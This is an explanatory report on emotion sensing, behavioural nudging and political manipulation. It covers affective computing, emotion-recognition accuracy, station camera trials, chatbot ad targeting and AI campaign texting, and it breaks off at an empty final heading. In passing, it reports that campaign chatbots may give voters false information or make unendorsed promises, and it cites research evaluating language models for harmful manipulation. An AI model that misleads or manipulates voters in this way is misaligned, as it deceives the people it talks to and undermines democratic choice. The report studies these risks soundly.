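# Emotion sensing, behavioural nudging and democratic participation

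## Emotion sensing, nudging and manipulation: the basic ideas

Emotion sensing means collecting signals from people, such as their voice, face, pulse or typed messages, and using software to estimate how they feel. Whoever holds the estimate can use it to decide what to show a person next, when to show it and in what tone. When the content is political, this may affect how people vote, what they sign and how they discuss public affairs.

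In an invented example, Maria asks the assistant on her phone what time the local clinic closes. She speaks faster and at a higher pitch than usual, and software scores the recording as probably anxious. Her town will soon vote on a new tax to fund the clinic, and the campaign against the tax has prepared two messages, one explaining what it would cost each household and one warning that the money will vanish and the clinic will close anyway. The advertising system picks the warning for Maria. She watches it to the end and signs the campaign's petition. The system records that the warning worked on someone scored as anxious, which makes it slightly more likely to pick the warning next time.

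The commercial half of this story has a counterpart in real patents. In *On manipulation by emotional AI*, Bakir, Laffer and colleagues (2024) cite Amazon patents for voice assistants that would gauge emotion from speech to tailor services, ads and products. A patent shows that a company has considered an idea, but it isn't evidence that the company sells a product based on it.

### Affect and affective computing

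Affect is the broad word for feeling, covering moods and bodily arousal as well as named emotions such as anger. An emotion in the narrower sense is an episode. In *An Argument for Basic Emotions*, Ekman (1992) writes that such episodes, among other things, start quickly, last a short time and arrive unbidden. A jolt of fear fits that description, but a week of low mood does not. Anyone hoping to exploit Maria's feelings would want to know which she was experiencing, because a jolt of fear may pass before the advertisement loads.

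The engineering side of the subject can be dated fairly exactly to 1995, when Rosalind Picard, an electrical engineer at the MIT Media Lab, circulated *Affective Computing*, the technical report that gave the field its name. The report defined affective computing as computing that "relates to, arises from, or influences emotions". Her book of the same title (Picard, 1997) changed the last part to "deliberately influences emotions". The added word introduces intention, which much of the later worry about the field concerns.

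In *Affective Computing*, a memoir for the first issue of a journal devoted to the field, Picard (2010) recalled that she had not wanted to work on emotion. But during years of work on computer vision, she kept finding that nobody knew how to give a machine a sense of what matters to a person. She turned to psychologists for help and found more than a hundred definitions of emotion and no agreement among them. A journal rejected her 1995 report, and one reviewer thought it better suited to an in-flight magazine. She still renamed her research group "Affective Computing" that August.

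Evidence from neurology helped persuade Picard. Patients with frontal lobe damage and an impaired ability to feel spend far too long on decisions that other people make easily. She concluded that too little emotion harms reasoning, just as too much does. If sound judgement needs emotion, a political message is not suspect merely because it stirs emotion.

The 1995 report also describes an imaginary piano-teaching program that watches the pupil's face as well as listening to the notes. When the pupil is pleased and playing well, the program "might nudge you with more challenging exercises"; when it detects frustration and many mistakes, it slows down and offers encouragement. Picard meant "nudge" in the everyday sense, thirteen years before economists made it a technical term. But the program already senses, estimates and adjusts, just as the advertising system does with Maria. The piano teacher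 seems harmless because the pupil wants to learn the piano and the program helps her do it, whereas Maria never asked anyone to change her mind about a tax.

When Picard lectured at MIT to mark the book's publication, the concerns raised already included invasion of privacy and computers that might feign feeling and "manipulate or deceive us", according to MIT News' *Picard lecture explores computers' affective potential*. The technology was still modest. Tuschling and Weber-Guskar, in *Normative Issues of Affective Computing*, place the field's breakthrough around 2010, when facial recognition improved and wearable sensors became easier to get, and they describe its later merger with machine learning. Bakir and colleagues distinguish between the two main ways of estimating emotion now, which are measuring bodily signals such as facial expression, voice or heart activity, and drawing inferences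 from what people write, post and respond to online.

On both routes, the software infers the emotion. Picard wrote in the book that "recognizing emotions" should be taken to mean inferring an emotional state from expressions, behaviour and reasoning about the situation, because only the person has full access to that state. She proposed judging the software against another human observer, who does better than chance but is not perfect. A program's estimate of Maria's emotion is therefore distinct from what she actually feels, and how often the two agree is an empirical question.

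### Two ways of describing an emotion

Before software can estimate an emotion, its designers have to choose what form the answer will take. There are two main options.

One way to describe emotions is with a short list of categories. Ekman held that a few basic emotions have distinctive facial expressions found in all human groups, and by that test he identified six: fear, anger, sadness, happiness, disgust and surprise. Picard compared lists by different theorists and found that fear, anger, sadness and joy appear most often, followed by disgust and surprise, but that the lists otherwise diverge, ranging from two basic emotions to twenty. A program built this way returns a label or a probability for each label, such as 0.7 for anxious and 0.2 for angry. Psychologists dispute how reliably particular facial expressions correspond to particular emotions.

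The other option is to place feelings on scales instead of choosing them from a list. Valence runs from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal from sleepy or calm to highly activated. The classic version is a circle. Russell (1980), in *A Circumplex Model of Affect*, gave 36 students in Vancouver 28 words for feelings and had them sort the words into eight groups. The students then arranged the names of the groups around a circle, with opposites facing each other and similar feelings side by side. Ten of the 36 produced exactly the order Russell had predicted, and so did the average of all the answers. With pleasure at 0 degrees and arousal at 90, "happy" was at about 8 degrees and "excited" at about 49.

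In the sorting, 22 of the 36 students put "afraid" under distress and 11 put it under arousal. Russell took this as a sign that emotion words have no sharp boundaries and that each blends into the next around the circle. However, Russell's evidence was about words and people's reports of their own states. The circle describes how people think and talk about feeling, and it offers no method for working out where someone falls on it from a recording of their voice.

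Which option is better depends on the job. Picard's piano teacher needs to tell frustration from interest, so categories suit it. For television news she preferred the two scales, because stories that raise arousal draw viewers while too much negativity puts them off. Picard also pointed out that the scales place intense fear and anger in the same region, unpleasant and highly aroused. This weakness matters in politics. If the software returns only the two scores for Maria, the campaign cannot tell whether she is frightened or furious, and a message that suits a frightened voter may be wrong for a furious one.

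### Nudges and hypernudges

The estimate has an effect only when someone acts on it, and that action is usually called a nudge. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein introduced the term in their 2008 book *Nudge*. They called the way options are presented to people "choice architecture". A nudge is any feature of that presentation that predictably changes behaviour without forbidding an option or changing the economic incentives much. In their well-known example, a cafeteria manager puts the fruit in front of the chocolate cake, and more people take fruit even though cake is still available at the same price.

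The cafeteria's layout is the same for every customer and stays fixed until somebody rearranges it. In *‘Hypernudge’*, the legal scholar Yeung (2016) argued that software had made possible nudges that are personalised and continuously updated from data, which Yeung called "hypernudges". Yeung compared a speed hump with the navigation in Google Maps. A driver may ignore either one, but the hump has the same effect on an ambulance as on a speeding teenager, whereas the navigation follows each car and redraws the route whenever the driver turns off it.

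In Yeung's account, three flows of data keep a hypernudge up to date. First, the software adjusts what a person sees in response to that person's behaviour and changing surroundings. Second, it sends data back to whoever designed the choice, who can store it and use it for other purposes. Third, it adjusts the choices offered to everyone in response to trends across the population. In Maria's case, the first flow means that her petition signature affects which advertisement she sees tomorrow, and the third means that thousands of strangers' signatures affect it too.

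A hypernudge need not involve emotion. Yeung's main example is a search engine. Users are free to read every result but seldom look past the first page or two, so whoever ranks the results steers what people read. Such a system can also use estimates of users' emotions, which are perhaps unusually revealing.

Yeung concluded that commercial hypernudging, left unchecked, "may seriously erode our capacity for democratic participation". One reason for concern is that the companies that use it have far more power than any individual user. Another is scale, since one change by a company such as Facebook can affect millions of people at once, while a speed hump affects a car or two. Yeung argued from legal and political theory about where the technique could lead. The argument needs to be tested against measurements of what people do, which Yeung did not set out to provide.

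### Persuasion, manipulation and coercion

Campaigns have always tried to change minds, and most of what they do is unobjectionable, so it helps to name the different methods they use. Maria's vote on the clinic tax can illustrate each one.

Rational persuasion works through reasons and evidence that the person can examine and reject. The campaign sends Maria the town's budget and argues that the clinic could be funded without a new tax. She can check the figures, and if they are wrong, the argument should fail to persuade her.

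Nudging works by changing how a choice is presented. The town's website puts the date of the vote and the address of the polling station at the top of its front page. This makes Maria more likely to turn up, although she learns nothing about the merits of the tax.

Manipulation bypasses a person's judgement or exploits a weakness in it. The campaign learns that Maria is anxious late at night, so it sends her the warning about closure then. It hints, without evidence, that her own treatment will stop, and relies on her not to check.

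Coercion narrows the options themselves, usually through a threat. For example, Maria's employer tells her that anyone who refuses to sign the petition will lose their job.

The borders are less clear than the examples suggest. In *Between Reason and Coercion*, Blumenthal-Barby (2012) describes the usual scheme in bioethics as having only three categories: reason and argument at one end, irresistible threats at the other, and manipulation for everything in between. On that scheme, even the helpful website counts as manipulation unless one can show that it works by giving reasons. More recent work from Google DeepMind, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), treats nudging as related to manipulation but distinct from it, and reserves "manipulation" for influence that deliberately circumvents or degrades a person's capacity to reason. *An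 Elusive Concept* (Cohen, 2025) acknowledges that philosophers have no agreed general theory to settle where the borders lie.

An emotionally targeted message may or may not be manipulative, depending on how the campaign uses what the software detects. The software might detect that Maria is worried about the clinic. If the campaign responds with accurate information about the clinic, it has used her emotion to find out what she cares about. If it waits for her worry to peak and then exploits it, it has used the same estimate to bypass her judgement.

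### From a voice to a vote

Democratic participation here covers voting, signing petitions, protesting, and discussing public matters. Signing an online petition takes a few seconds and leaves a record that software can collect at once. A vote is secret, so the system that chose Maria's advertisement cannot record how she voted and must use substitutes such as clicks and signatures. A protest takes an afternoon or more and sometimes carries risk. Discussion always involves someone else, so a message aimed at Maria can also reach her brother, whom no one has scored.

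The route from sensing to any of these acts has five links.

1. Signal: a device or platform records something about the person, here a few seconds of speech.
2. Estimate: software turns the recording into a label or a score, here "probably anxious".
3. Choice of nudge: a person or a program uses the estimate to select a message, a moment or a tone, here the warning about closure.
4. Response: the person does something, or does nothing. Maria signs.
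5. Learning: the system records the response and adjusts its later choices, for Maria and for people it takes to resemble her.

A claim that emotion sensing changes democratic participation depends on every one of these links holding, and losses at each link multiply. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a campaign reaches 10,000 people, of whom 2,000 are anxious, and the software correctly identifies 1,200 of those. Suppose also that the warning persuades 12 of the 1,200, or one in a hundred, whom the ordinary message would not have persuaded. If half of the 12 vote accordingly, the campaign gains six votes, minus any it loses because the software wrongly scored calm people as anxious and the warning put them off. Six votes could decide a very close local ballot but would make no difference in most others. Real figures might be larger or smaller at any step, but a strong result at one link,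 such as very accurate software, cannot make up for a missing link later on.

The fifth link complicates the calculation. A system may learn from Maria's repeated clicks that the warning works on her, even if its reading of her voice was meaningless. It would then be steering her successfully without any help from the emotion estimate. Showing that emotion sensing itself makes a difference requires comparing the system with the same system running without the estimate.

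## Where emotion data are collected and who holds them

The data used to estimate Maria's mood can come from very different sources. A social platform holds years of her reactions and comments under her name, while a camera at a railway station records a few seconds of her face with no name attached. For politics, who holds the data and whether they can link it to a particular voter matter at least as much as how much it shows about her emotions.

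### Platforms, phone calls and voice assistants

The most ordinary source of emotion data is the reaction button. Since February 2016, Facebook has let users respond to a post with Love, Haha, Wow, Sad or Angry as well as Like. Each tap records how a named person responded to a particular item, or at least how they wanted to seem to respond. Software can infer more from the text of posts and comments. Platforms routinely collect all this and keep it with the person's account. Facebook has also used reactions to rank posts. People seldom see what a company infers from their clicks and writing, but a document leaked in 2017 described Facebook's inferences about teenagers' moods.

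Call centres analyse voices with software from firms such as the American company Cogito. The software tracks the tone, pace and pauses of a call and prompts the agent to slow down or show more sympathy. Large companies, including the insurer MetLife, have used it in everyday business. The company running the call centre or its supplier holds the recording. Callers usually hear a notice that the call is being recorded, but it rarely mentions emotion analysis.

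Patents for detecting emotion through voice assistants do not always become products. Bakir and colleagues cite Amazon's patents. Spotify also obtained one in 2021, for choosing music from the emotion in a user's speech, but later said that it had never built the feature and had no plans to. Amazon did sell one such product, the Halo wristband, which it launched in 2020 and discontinued in 2023. An optional feature scored the wearer's voice for positivity and energy, which are close to valence and arousal.

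Newer assistants can respond to tone without producing an emotion score. OpenAI said the new voice mode it released for ChatGPT in 2024 could sense and respond to users' emotions. The model processes the sound of speech as well as the words, so it can respond gently to a shaky voice without generating a label such as "anxious". A user who asked OpenAI for its emotion data about them might find none, even though their emotion had affected the reply.

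### Cars, watches and headbands

Driver-monitoring cameras track the eyelids, gaze and head position. They are now routine in the EU, which has required drowsiness warnings in all new cars since July 2024, and drivers see the warnings. But these systems detect tiredness and inattention, not fear or anger, and EU rules keep the data inside the car. The industry in China has been more ambitious. *Emotional Entanglement* (2021), an investigation of the Chinese market by the free-expression organisation ARTICLE 19, treats driving as one of three main uses of emotion recognition and includes insurance companies among those involved.

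Smartwatches record heart rate, and some also measure the skin's electrical conductivity, which rises with sweat. Several makers turn these readings into a stress score and usually store it in the wearer's online account. Wearers generally know about the score, since many bought the watch to see the numbers. The score mostly measures arousal, so running for a bus can raise it as easily as a quarrel can.

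Devices that measure the brain's electrical activity are much rarer. *How AI-Powered Emotional Surveillance Can Threaten Personal Autonomy and Democracy* (Uguz, 2025) describes trials in which thousands of Chinese schoolchildren wore headbands that were supposed to show who was not paying attention. The headbands were made by BrainCo, an American start-up. A primary school in Zhejiang province stopped using them in 2019 after parents objected.

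### Cameras in public places

Emotion sensing in a station is harder for commuters to avoid than sensing by a smartwatch, which nobody has to buy. ARTICLE 19 noted that all three Chinese uses it studied take place where people have little choice about being present and no real way to opt out. The same is true of cameras in shops, though there is less evidence that shops use them to sense emotions. Walmart, for example, only applied for a patent on detecting unhappy customers at the checkout from their faces.

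Two British railway trials often get mixed up. Uguz, for instance, writes that Transport for London, which runs the Underground, aimed to measure satisfaction and attract advertisers. But those aims come from the documents of Network Rail, the state-owned company responsible for Britain's main railway lines and largest stations.

The Underground trial ran at Willesden Green, in north-west London, from October 2022 to the end of September 2023. According to *Smart Stations*, an internal Transport for London review, software checked live CCTV for a list of behaviours and alerted station supervisors. None of the behaviours required reading a facial expression. The cameras had no microphones, and the system blurred faces and kept images for 14 days.

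Two parts of the trial came close to emotion sensing. The project team wanted to detect aggression but could not, partly because of the training data required, so they detected raised arms instead. This produced 66 alerts, including those from staged tests. The team also set alerts for people who might be in danger of harming themselves, and based some of the alerts' time limits on behaviour before past suicide attempts. One alert went off whenever someone sat on a bench for more than ten minutes. This happened 1,953 times, presumably mostly with people waiting for a train.

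After six months, managers extended the trial to pursue fare dodgers. Within a year, they had adapted a system designed around anonymity to recognise individuals. They approved removing the blur from the faces of people evading fares, and asked for the ability to link incidents involving the same person and to keep images of repeat offenders for longer. Station staff filed too few reports to build a case against anyone, and the trial then ended.

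Network Rail's trial involved emotion detection, according to documents that the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch obtained through a freedom of information request. Big Brother Watch's *UK train stations trialled Amazon emotion detection that could feed you adverts* (2024) reported that eight stations, including Euston and Waterloo in London and Manchester Piccadilly, had tried Amazon's software with their CCTV over the previous two years. Cameras photographed passengers at the ticket barriers, and Amazon's image-analysis service, Rekognition, processed the pictures. Network Rail had written that estimating whether passengers were happy, sad or angry could help "measure satisfaction" and "maximise advertising and retail revenue" (Lancefield, 2024, *Network Rail denies using AI cameras to detect passengers’ emotions*).

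It remains unclear whether the software ever analysed anyone's emotions. A Network Rail spokesperson told the PA news agency that it had not, and that the part of the scheme recording age and gender had ended. But Security Today's *UK train stations tested CCTV cameras with emotion recognition tech* reports that Gregory Butler, the head of Purple Transform, a company working on the trials, told WIRED that the emotion feature was discontinued during the tests and that no images were stored while it was active. These accounts are hard to reconcile, since a feature that was active presumably analysed something. Big Brother Watch complained to the Information Commissioner, Britain's data protection regulator, that Network Rail had run the scheme "with no public awareness".

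ViaQuatro, the company that runs Line 4 of the São Paulo metro, installed advertising doors with cameras at seven stations, according to Judge Patrícia Martins Conceição's judgment in a São Paulo court. The software came from the American firm AdMobilize, according to Biometric Update's *Metro facial biometrics, emotion, gender detection system legitimacy disputed in Brazil court*. It inferred the emotion, gender and age of people passing by so that ViaQuatro could tailor later advertising. The digital rights group Access Now estimated that around 350,000 people were affected.

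Idec, a Brazilian consumer institute, sued ViaQuatro in 2018. In May 2021 a court ordered the company to stop (Biometric Update, *Court orders suspension of facial recognition use in Sao Paulo metro*) and set damages at 100,000 reais. On 10 May 2023 an appeal court found that too low and raised it to 500,000 reais, about US$100,000 at the time (Idec, *ViaQuatro is fined in R$ 500,000*, 2023). Divided among 350,000 people, that is less than one and a half reais each. ViaQuatro could still appeal. Idec's lawyer described the doors as "a kind of forced market research" because the passengers had never agreed to take part.

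The Chinese evidence covers more uses, but much of it is old. ARTICLE 19's 2021 report covered 27 companies, according to Taipei Times (2021). It described police using emotion recognition to identify "suspicious" people and help with interrogations, schools using it to monitor pupils' attentiveness, and private companies using it to decide who could get credit. ARTICLE 19 called some of these uses trials and found little sign of oversight or public consultation. The young people it heard from mostly felt distrust, anxiety or indifference about such systems in education. *China leads in emotion recognition tech, reinforces privacy rules to tackle abuse* (2021), an article in the state-run newspaper Global Times, opens with a highway checkpoint where software flags passengers as unusually nervous and officers then find drugs in their car. The article presents this scene as a vignette, not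 as a documented arrest.

More recently, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, published *The Party's AI* in December 2025 with support from the Human Rights Foundation (Human Rights Foundation, *HRF-Sponsored Research on AI and China Featured in The Washington Post*, 2025). An account of the study carried by the Californian broadcaster KION describes a push for "smart prisons" in which AI tracks where prisoners are and what they do. An interview about the research, Global Issues' *The State Is Using Generative AI to Engineer Reality Through Informational Gaslighting* (2026), also describes emotion recognition in prisons, where the authorities could "theoretically" flag people for how they feel. These sources suggest that official interest has lasted, but they do not show how widely prisons use the technology or what happens to prisoners whom the software scores as angry.

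There is also little sign that China exports emotion recognition. In 2021 ARTICLE 19 found no company with immediate plans to do so. Radio Free Asia's *China’s homegrown tech boosts global surveillance, social controls* (2025) describes exports that include cameras linked to facial recognition and number-plate readers, which identify people but do not estimate how they feel.

Democratic governments have shown an interest too. Uguz mentions iBorderCtrl, a border-screening system tested in some EU countries that was meant to work like a lie detector on travellers from outside the EU. In Britain, the Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* deals mainly with facial recognition by the police, but Computer Weekly reports that the Home Office will also consider whether new rules should cover emotion detection, including software that might identify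 suicidal intent. The consultation is not evidence that police already use this technology.

### What people tell chatbots

If Maria asks a chatbot whether her treatment will continue after the clinic closes, she states her worry and its cause directly, whereas a camera system would have to infer the worry from her face. The company that runs the chatbot holds the conversation, often under an account in her name. Some of these conversations are about politics. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* reports that a study for Orchestra, a Democratic-aligned public relations firm, estimated that people asked chatbots 650,000 questions about politics every week.

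Companies now use such conversations for advertising, and Meta is the clearest case. On 1 October 2025 it announced that from 16 December it would use conversations with its assistant, Meta AI, to help decide which ads and recommendations people see. Roytburg (2025) reported that the change covers the assistant in Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and the company's smart glasses, and that Meta would notify users. It applies to both voice and text. The Decoder's *Meta will start using chatbot conversations to target ads* gives the example of someone who discusses hiking with the assistant and can then expect more ads, posts and groups about hiking.

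Meta says it excludes sensitive subjects such as religion, health and political views. That should keep Maria's opinion of the tax out of the advertising system, if the filter works. Feelings are harder to filter because people rarely discuss them as a separate topic. A message about sleeping badly might count as health, but a message about dreading the end of the month probably would not. Meta's announcement, however, concerned the topics people discuss, such as hiking, rather than estimates of their emotions. Thirty-six advocates asked the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, to halt the plan before it took effect, according to EPIC's *Advocates Urge FTC to Halt Meta’s Plan to Use AI Chatbot Data* (2025).

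OpenAI followed in January 2026, announcing a test of ads in ChatGPT for some American users. It said it would match the ads to the conversation, keep them away from subjects such as mental health and politics, and not sell conversations to advertisers. An advertiser can benefit from a conversation without seeing it, because the company that holds the conversation chooses who sees the ad.

### Political collection

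Researchers and political consultants were studying voters' faces well before chatbots arrived. In 2013 Daniel McDuff, Rosalind Picard and colleagues published a study of people who let their webcams film them as they watched clips of a 2012 debate between Barack Obama and Mitt Romney. Software predicted which candidate the viewers preferred from their facial movements, with better-than-chance accuracy. The same expression could mean different things, since a supporter may smile at a good line and an opponent at a bad one. The viewers had volunteered and the researchers knew which clip each was watching, which made the task much easier than inferring a stranger's politics from their face in the street.

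Consultants in what became known as "neuropolitics" offered campaigns similar methods, along with measurements of sweat and brain activity. They mainly used facial coding, which classifies small movements of the face and interprets them as emotions. Kevin Randall reported in *The New York Times* in 2015 that a digital billboard for a congressional candidate in Mexico City had contained a camera and software that estimated the emotions of passers-by. People walking past had little reason to suspect this. The billboard shows that a campaign collected such data, but not that the data won it any votes.

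By 2026, campaigns could use chatbots to ask voters what was on their minds. The first conversational AI robocaller in an American campaign dates from 2023, when the congressional candidate Shamaine Daniels used one in Pennsylvania, according to Schneier on Security's *AI and the Future of American Politics* (2025). Newer systems work by text message. A person usually writes and sends the first text, and the software takes over if the voter replies, according to a Republican strategist in NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?*. One supplier, Convos, worked with ten campaigns in 2025 and had signed up about fifty by July 2026. It trains its chatbots on the candidate's website, past remarks and talking points, and voters can text back at any time until the campaign ends (Deseret News, 2026).

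Few people talk to these systems at length. Marty Santalucia of Vector Political, another supplier, told NPR that 5 to 10% of people respond and that 10 to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts. So of every 1,000 people contacted, between 5 and 20 have a long conversation. His firm had sent 2.5 million texts and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one for every hundred texts. He said some people talk to the software for hours. A campaign could learn a great deal about those people, but they are unlikely to be typical voters.

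In June 2026 the texting company Subtext and its partner aKillion launched IONCandidate, a chatbot that replies in a candidate's voice. In their sales announcement, they say the system adds every exchange to the individual voter's file and uses the conversations to group voters for later messages. They also advertise "sentiment-based tagging". Sentiment analysis usually sorts text by whether it is positive or negative about something. This is emotion sensing in the broad sense, although the tag stored with a voter's name might show only that the voter dislikes a tax.

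The sales figures deserve less trust than the description of the product. According to the announcement, a campaign of nearly 71,000 texts had a 2% response rate, and nearly 14% of those who engaged became donors, making 115 contributions. But 2% of 71,000 is about 1,420 people, and 14% of those would be nearly 200 donors, who could not have made only 115 contributions. The figures are inconsistent unless "engaged" means something narrower than "responded".

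Whether voters know they are talking to a chatbot depends partly on where they live. NPR found that campaigns in North Dakota and California must disclose a virtual assistant in the first message, and that New Jersey may soon require disclosure too. Suppliers told NPR that their clients dislike saying publicly that they use the chatbots. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for the House in West Virginia, did so in CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*. He described himself as "personally pretty against AI" but used the chatbots to make voters feel listened to. Bayar (2026), in *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters*, warns that the software may give voters false information or make promises the campaign does not endorse. Even voters who know that a chatbot is replying may not realise that the campaign is recording their answers.

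Republicans have used a tool called Aaru to poll and test ads on voters simulated by AI agents instead of real voters, according to Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026). The results could suggest that people like Maria respond to warnings, even if no one has recorded her voice.

### Do the collections form one infrastructure?

Critics sometimes describe the collection of emotion data as a single system that tracks people's emotions from place to place. This would require an organisation that holds a person's record in one place to be able to identify the same person in another. Shared identifiers, data brokers and common software suppliers could each help it do so.

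A shared identifier is a detail, such as an email address or phone number, that appears in both sets of records. To match two lists, a company can use a fixed formula to turn each address into a code, and a platform can do the same with its users' addresses. Matching codes indicate the same person. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission took action against the online therapy company BetterHelp. It accused BetterHelp of promising to keep customers' health data private, then sharing their email addresses with Facebook and other platforms for advertising, which revealed that these people had sought therapy even without any other health data.

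Data brokers buy and sell records about people who have usually never heard of them. Joanne Kim, a researcher at Duke University, asked brokers for Americans' mental health data and reported in 2023 that eleven were willing to sell it, including data on people with depression or anxiety. Those conditions last, but if Ekman is right that emotions are brief, an estimate that Maria was frightened at 9.14 on Tuesday loses most of its value before anyone can sell it. A label such as "anxious person" would be worth more to a broker, even though one frightened moment is poor evidence for it.

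Shared suppliers are easy to find. Amazon sells Rekognition to many customers besides Network Rail. Smart Eye, which makes driver-monitoring systems, has owned Affectiva since 2021. Picard co-founded Affectiva, which became known for measuring viewers' reactions to ads. But two customers can use the same software without seeing each other's data, and the supplier would have to keep and combine their data to link them. ARTICLE 19 found that police bodies in China were willing to share data with companies to improve the companies' software, which is a step towards combining data in this way. It also warned that Chinese firms could pool data more easily if they set the international technical standards.

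Data from different sources have been combined most extensively within single organisations. Meta can combine a person's chats with their activity on Facebook and Instagram if the accounts are linked. An American campaign can attach a text conversation to a voter file, which typically already holds a name, an address and a record of which elections the person voted in. A campaign can also connect its records to Meta's, because advertisers can upload lists of phone numbers for Meta to match with its users. A campaign that learned by text that Maria feared for the clinic could therefore add her to a list and show its warning to the people on that list on Instagram. Each step uses an ordinary commercial tool, and the campaign would not need to buy data from a broker.

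The cameras in São Paulo and at British stations have no documented link to any of this. There is also no public evidence of a regular trade in moment-to-moment emotion estimates, though companies that took part in one would have little reason to advertise it. Station camera images differ from a voter file mainly because they come without names, and at Willesden Green managers wanted to identify the people in the images after about six months.

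## How signals become emotion estimates and how accurate they are

Maria's phone records a few seconds of speech as a long list of air-pressure readings. Software turns that list into the label "probably anxious" in several steps, and at each step someone has made a choice that affects what that label means.

### From a recording to a score

The software first converts the raw signal into a more useful description. Engineers used to choose by hand what to measure. They might measure the pitch, loudness and speed of a voice, the movements of particular facial muscles, the posture and gestures of a body, or the number of emotional words in a text. *Toward Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Generation with Large Language Models* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces how neural networks replaced this approach. A network that has processed a great deal of speech can turn any new recording into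 an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that similar recordings get similar lists. Embeddings capture subtler differences than measurements chosen by hand, but it is hard to tell what any one number represents.

Developers next train the software on thousands of examples. Annotators, who usually do not know the people recorded, watch, read or listen to each example and label it. A training program adjusts the software until its outputs match those labels as closely as possible, and developers then run it on unlabelled recordings. The software outputs probabilities if the annotators used emotion labels, or scores if they rated valence and arousal. Some datasets add a scale for dominance, the sense of being in control, which helps separate fear from anger because an angry person usually feels more in control than a frightened one.

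Many systems use several signals at once, and *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models* (2026) lists the main ways of combining them. Early fusion joins the descriptions of face, voice and words into one list before the software makes a prediction. Late fusion makes a separate prediction from each signal and combines them. Attention-based fusion falls between the two and learns how much weight to give each signal in each case. The choice matters most when the signals conflict. If Maria says "That's just wonderful" in a flat voice, she is probably being sarcastic, but a system that averages her cheerful words with her gloomy tone may score her as neutral.

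Multimodal language models, which accept sound and images as well as text, have made estimating emotions much easier. A developer can give one a video and ask in ordinary English how the speaker feels. Depending on the question, the model returns a label, a set of scores or a written explanation. Wu and colleagues report that these models now compete with specialised ones. A campaign that wanted emotion estimates would no longer need its own labelled data or an engineer who knew the field.

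### Whose judgement the software learns

Software trained this way learns to predict what annotators would say about a recording. If annotators tend to hear fast, high-pitched speech as anxious, the software will score Maria as anxious even when she is only in a hurry.

Annotators often disagree with one another, too. GoEmotions is a widely used collection of 58,000 Reddit comments, each labelled by three to five people with a choice of 27 emotions or "neutral". Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) calculated in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* that the annotators agreed completely on only 13.6% of the comments. Developers commonly keep only the most popular label, so a three-to-two vote is treated as if it were unanimous.

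Researchers can measure how far annotators' ratings differ from the speaker's own, provided they ask the speaker. In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) trained models on podcast clips rated by outside listeners. They then tested the models on unscripted monologues whose speakers had rated their own feelings straight afterwards. Their measure of agreement is 1 when two sets of ratings match perfectly and 0 when they do not match at all. For arousal, the sound-based model scored 0.48 against outside listeners' ratings and 0.03 against the speakers' own. Most of the models did better on valence, scoring around 0.3 against the speakers' own ratings.

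Better engineering would not have helped much, because the human listeners did no better. Agreement between their ratings and the speakers' own was −0.04 for arousal and 0.30 for valence, so a model that copied the listeners perfectly would have failed in the same way. Agreement was much higher, at 0.56 and 0.78, in a set of acted conversations where the actors rated themselves after watching the recordings, which put them in the position of observers. El-Tawil and colleagues think the delay probably explains part of the difference.

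One exception is monologues that mattered a lot to the speaker. The researchers had a language model rate each monologue's personal importance to the speaker from 1 to 5. The best model's agreement with speakers on valence rose to 0.8 in the group rated most important and fell to about zero in the groups rated least important. This matters for politics because campaigns care most about subjects that voters care about, as Maria cares about her clinic. But the finding covers only valence, and it depends on the language model's ratings, of which the researchers checked one in ten.

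Written conversation shows a similar gap. In simulated customer-service chats, *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) found agreement of only about 0.21, on a scale where 1 is perfect, between participants' reports of their emotions and outsiders' labels.

### What a face can show

Much of the commercial interest in emotion sensing rests on the belief that each emotion has a standard facial expression. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019), five researchers from psychology, neuroscience and computer science reviewed the evidence for that belief. They asked how often people who feel an emotion make the expected face, and how often people make that face without feeling the emotion. Both questions matter because a detector that treats scowls as anger works only if angry people scowl and other people mostly don't.

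People usually don't make the facial expression expected for their emotion, such as a scowl when they are angry. The review cites a statistical summary of 76 studies with 4,487 participants. The expected expression appeared in 22% of emotional episodes on average, ranging from 11% to 35% depending on the emotion. This is more often than chance would produce but far too rarely for diagnosis. There is hardly any evidence on how often the expression appears without the emotion, because most of the studies never reported it. Of 55 judo fighters who had just won their matches, only 8 gave the smile that people take to be a sign of real happiness, and all 8 were interacting with someone at the time.

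Culture adds to the variation. Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea see a threat in the wide-eyed, gasping face that Westerners read as fear. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers*, a study in northern Tanzania, found little evidence that people everywhere see the same emotions in the same faces. Expressions vary even among professional actors. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* reports that actors posing in response to detailed scenarios showed moderate consistency only for fear, happiness and surprise.

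Barrett and colleagues found no bodily measure that reliably identifies a single emotion, although stress-scoring watches rely on such measures. In anger, for example, skin conductivity may rise, fall or stay the same. Researchers therefore have to ask people how they feel or ask others to judge, and people are sometimes unaware of their feelings or cannot put them into words. In this field, "accuracy" nearly always means agreement between one human judgement and another.

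Other scientists think faces reveal more than this suggests. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* analysed 45,231 videos of people in North America, Europe and Japan reacting to emotional material, and found 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguished their experiences. The Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report* describes a commentary which argues that expressions can be meaningful without matching six basic emotions one to one. The commentary proposes measuring the voice, head and body as well as the face.

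These positions are closer than they look. Barrett and colleagues accept that faces carry information, but object to reading a fixed emotion off a fixed expression. Their evidence undermines products that do this, but is less damaging to software that learns its own patterns from face, voice and words together, because such software does not depend on every angry person scowling. It still needs labels to learn from, though, and there is still no independent measure of anger to base them on.

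### Errors that fall unevenly

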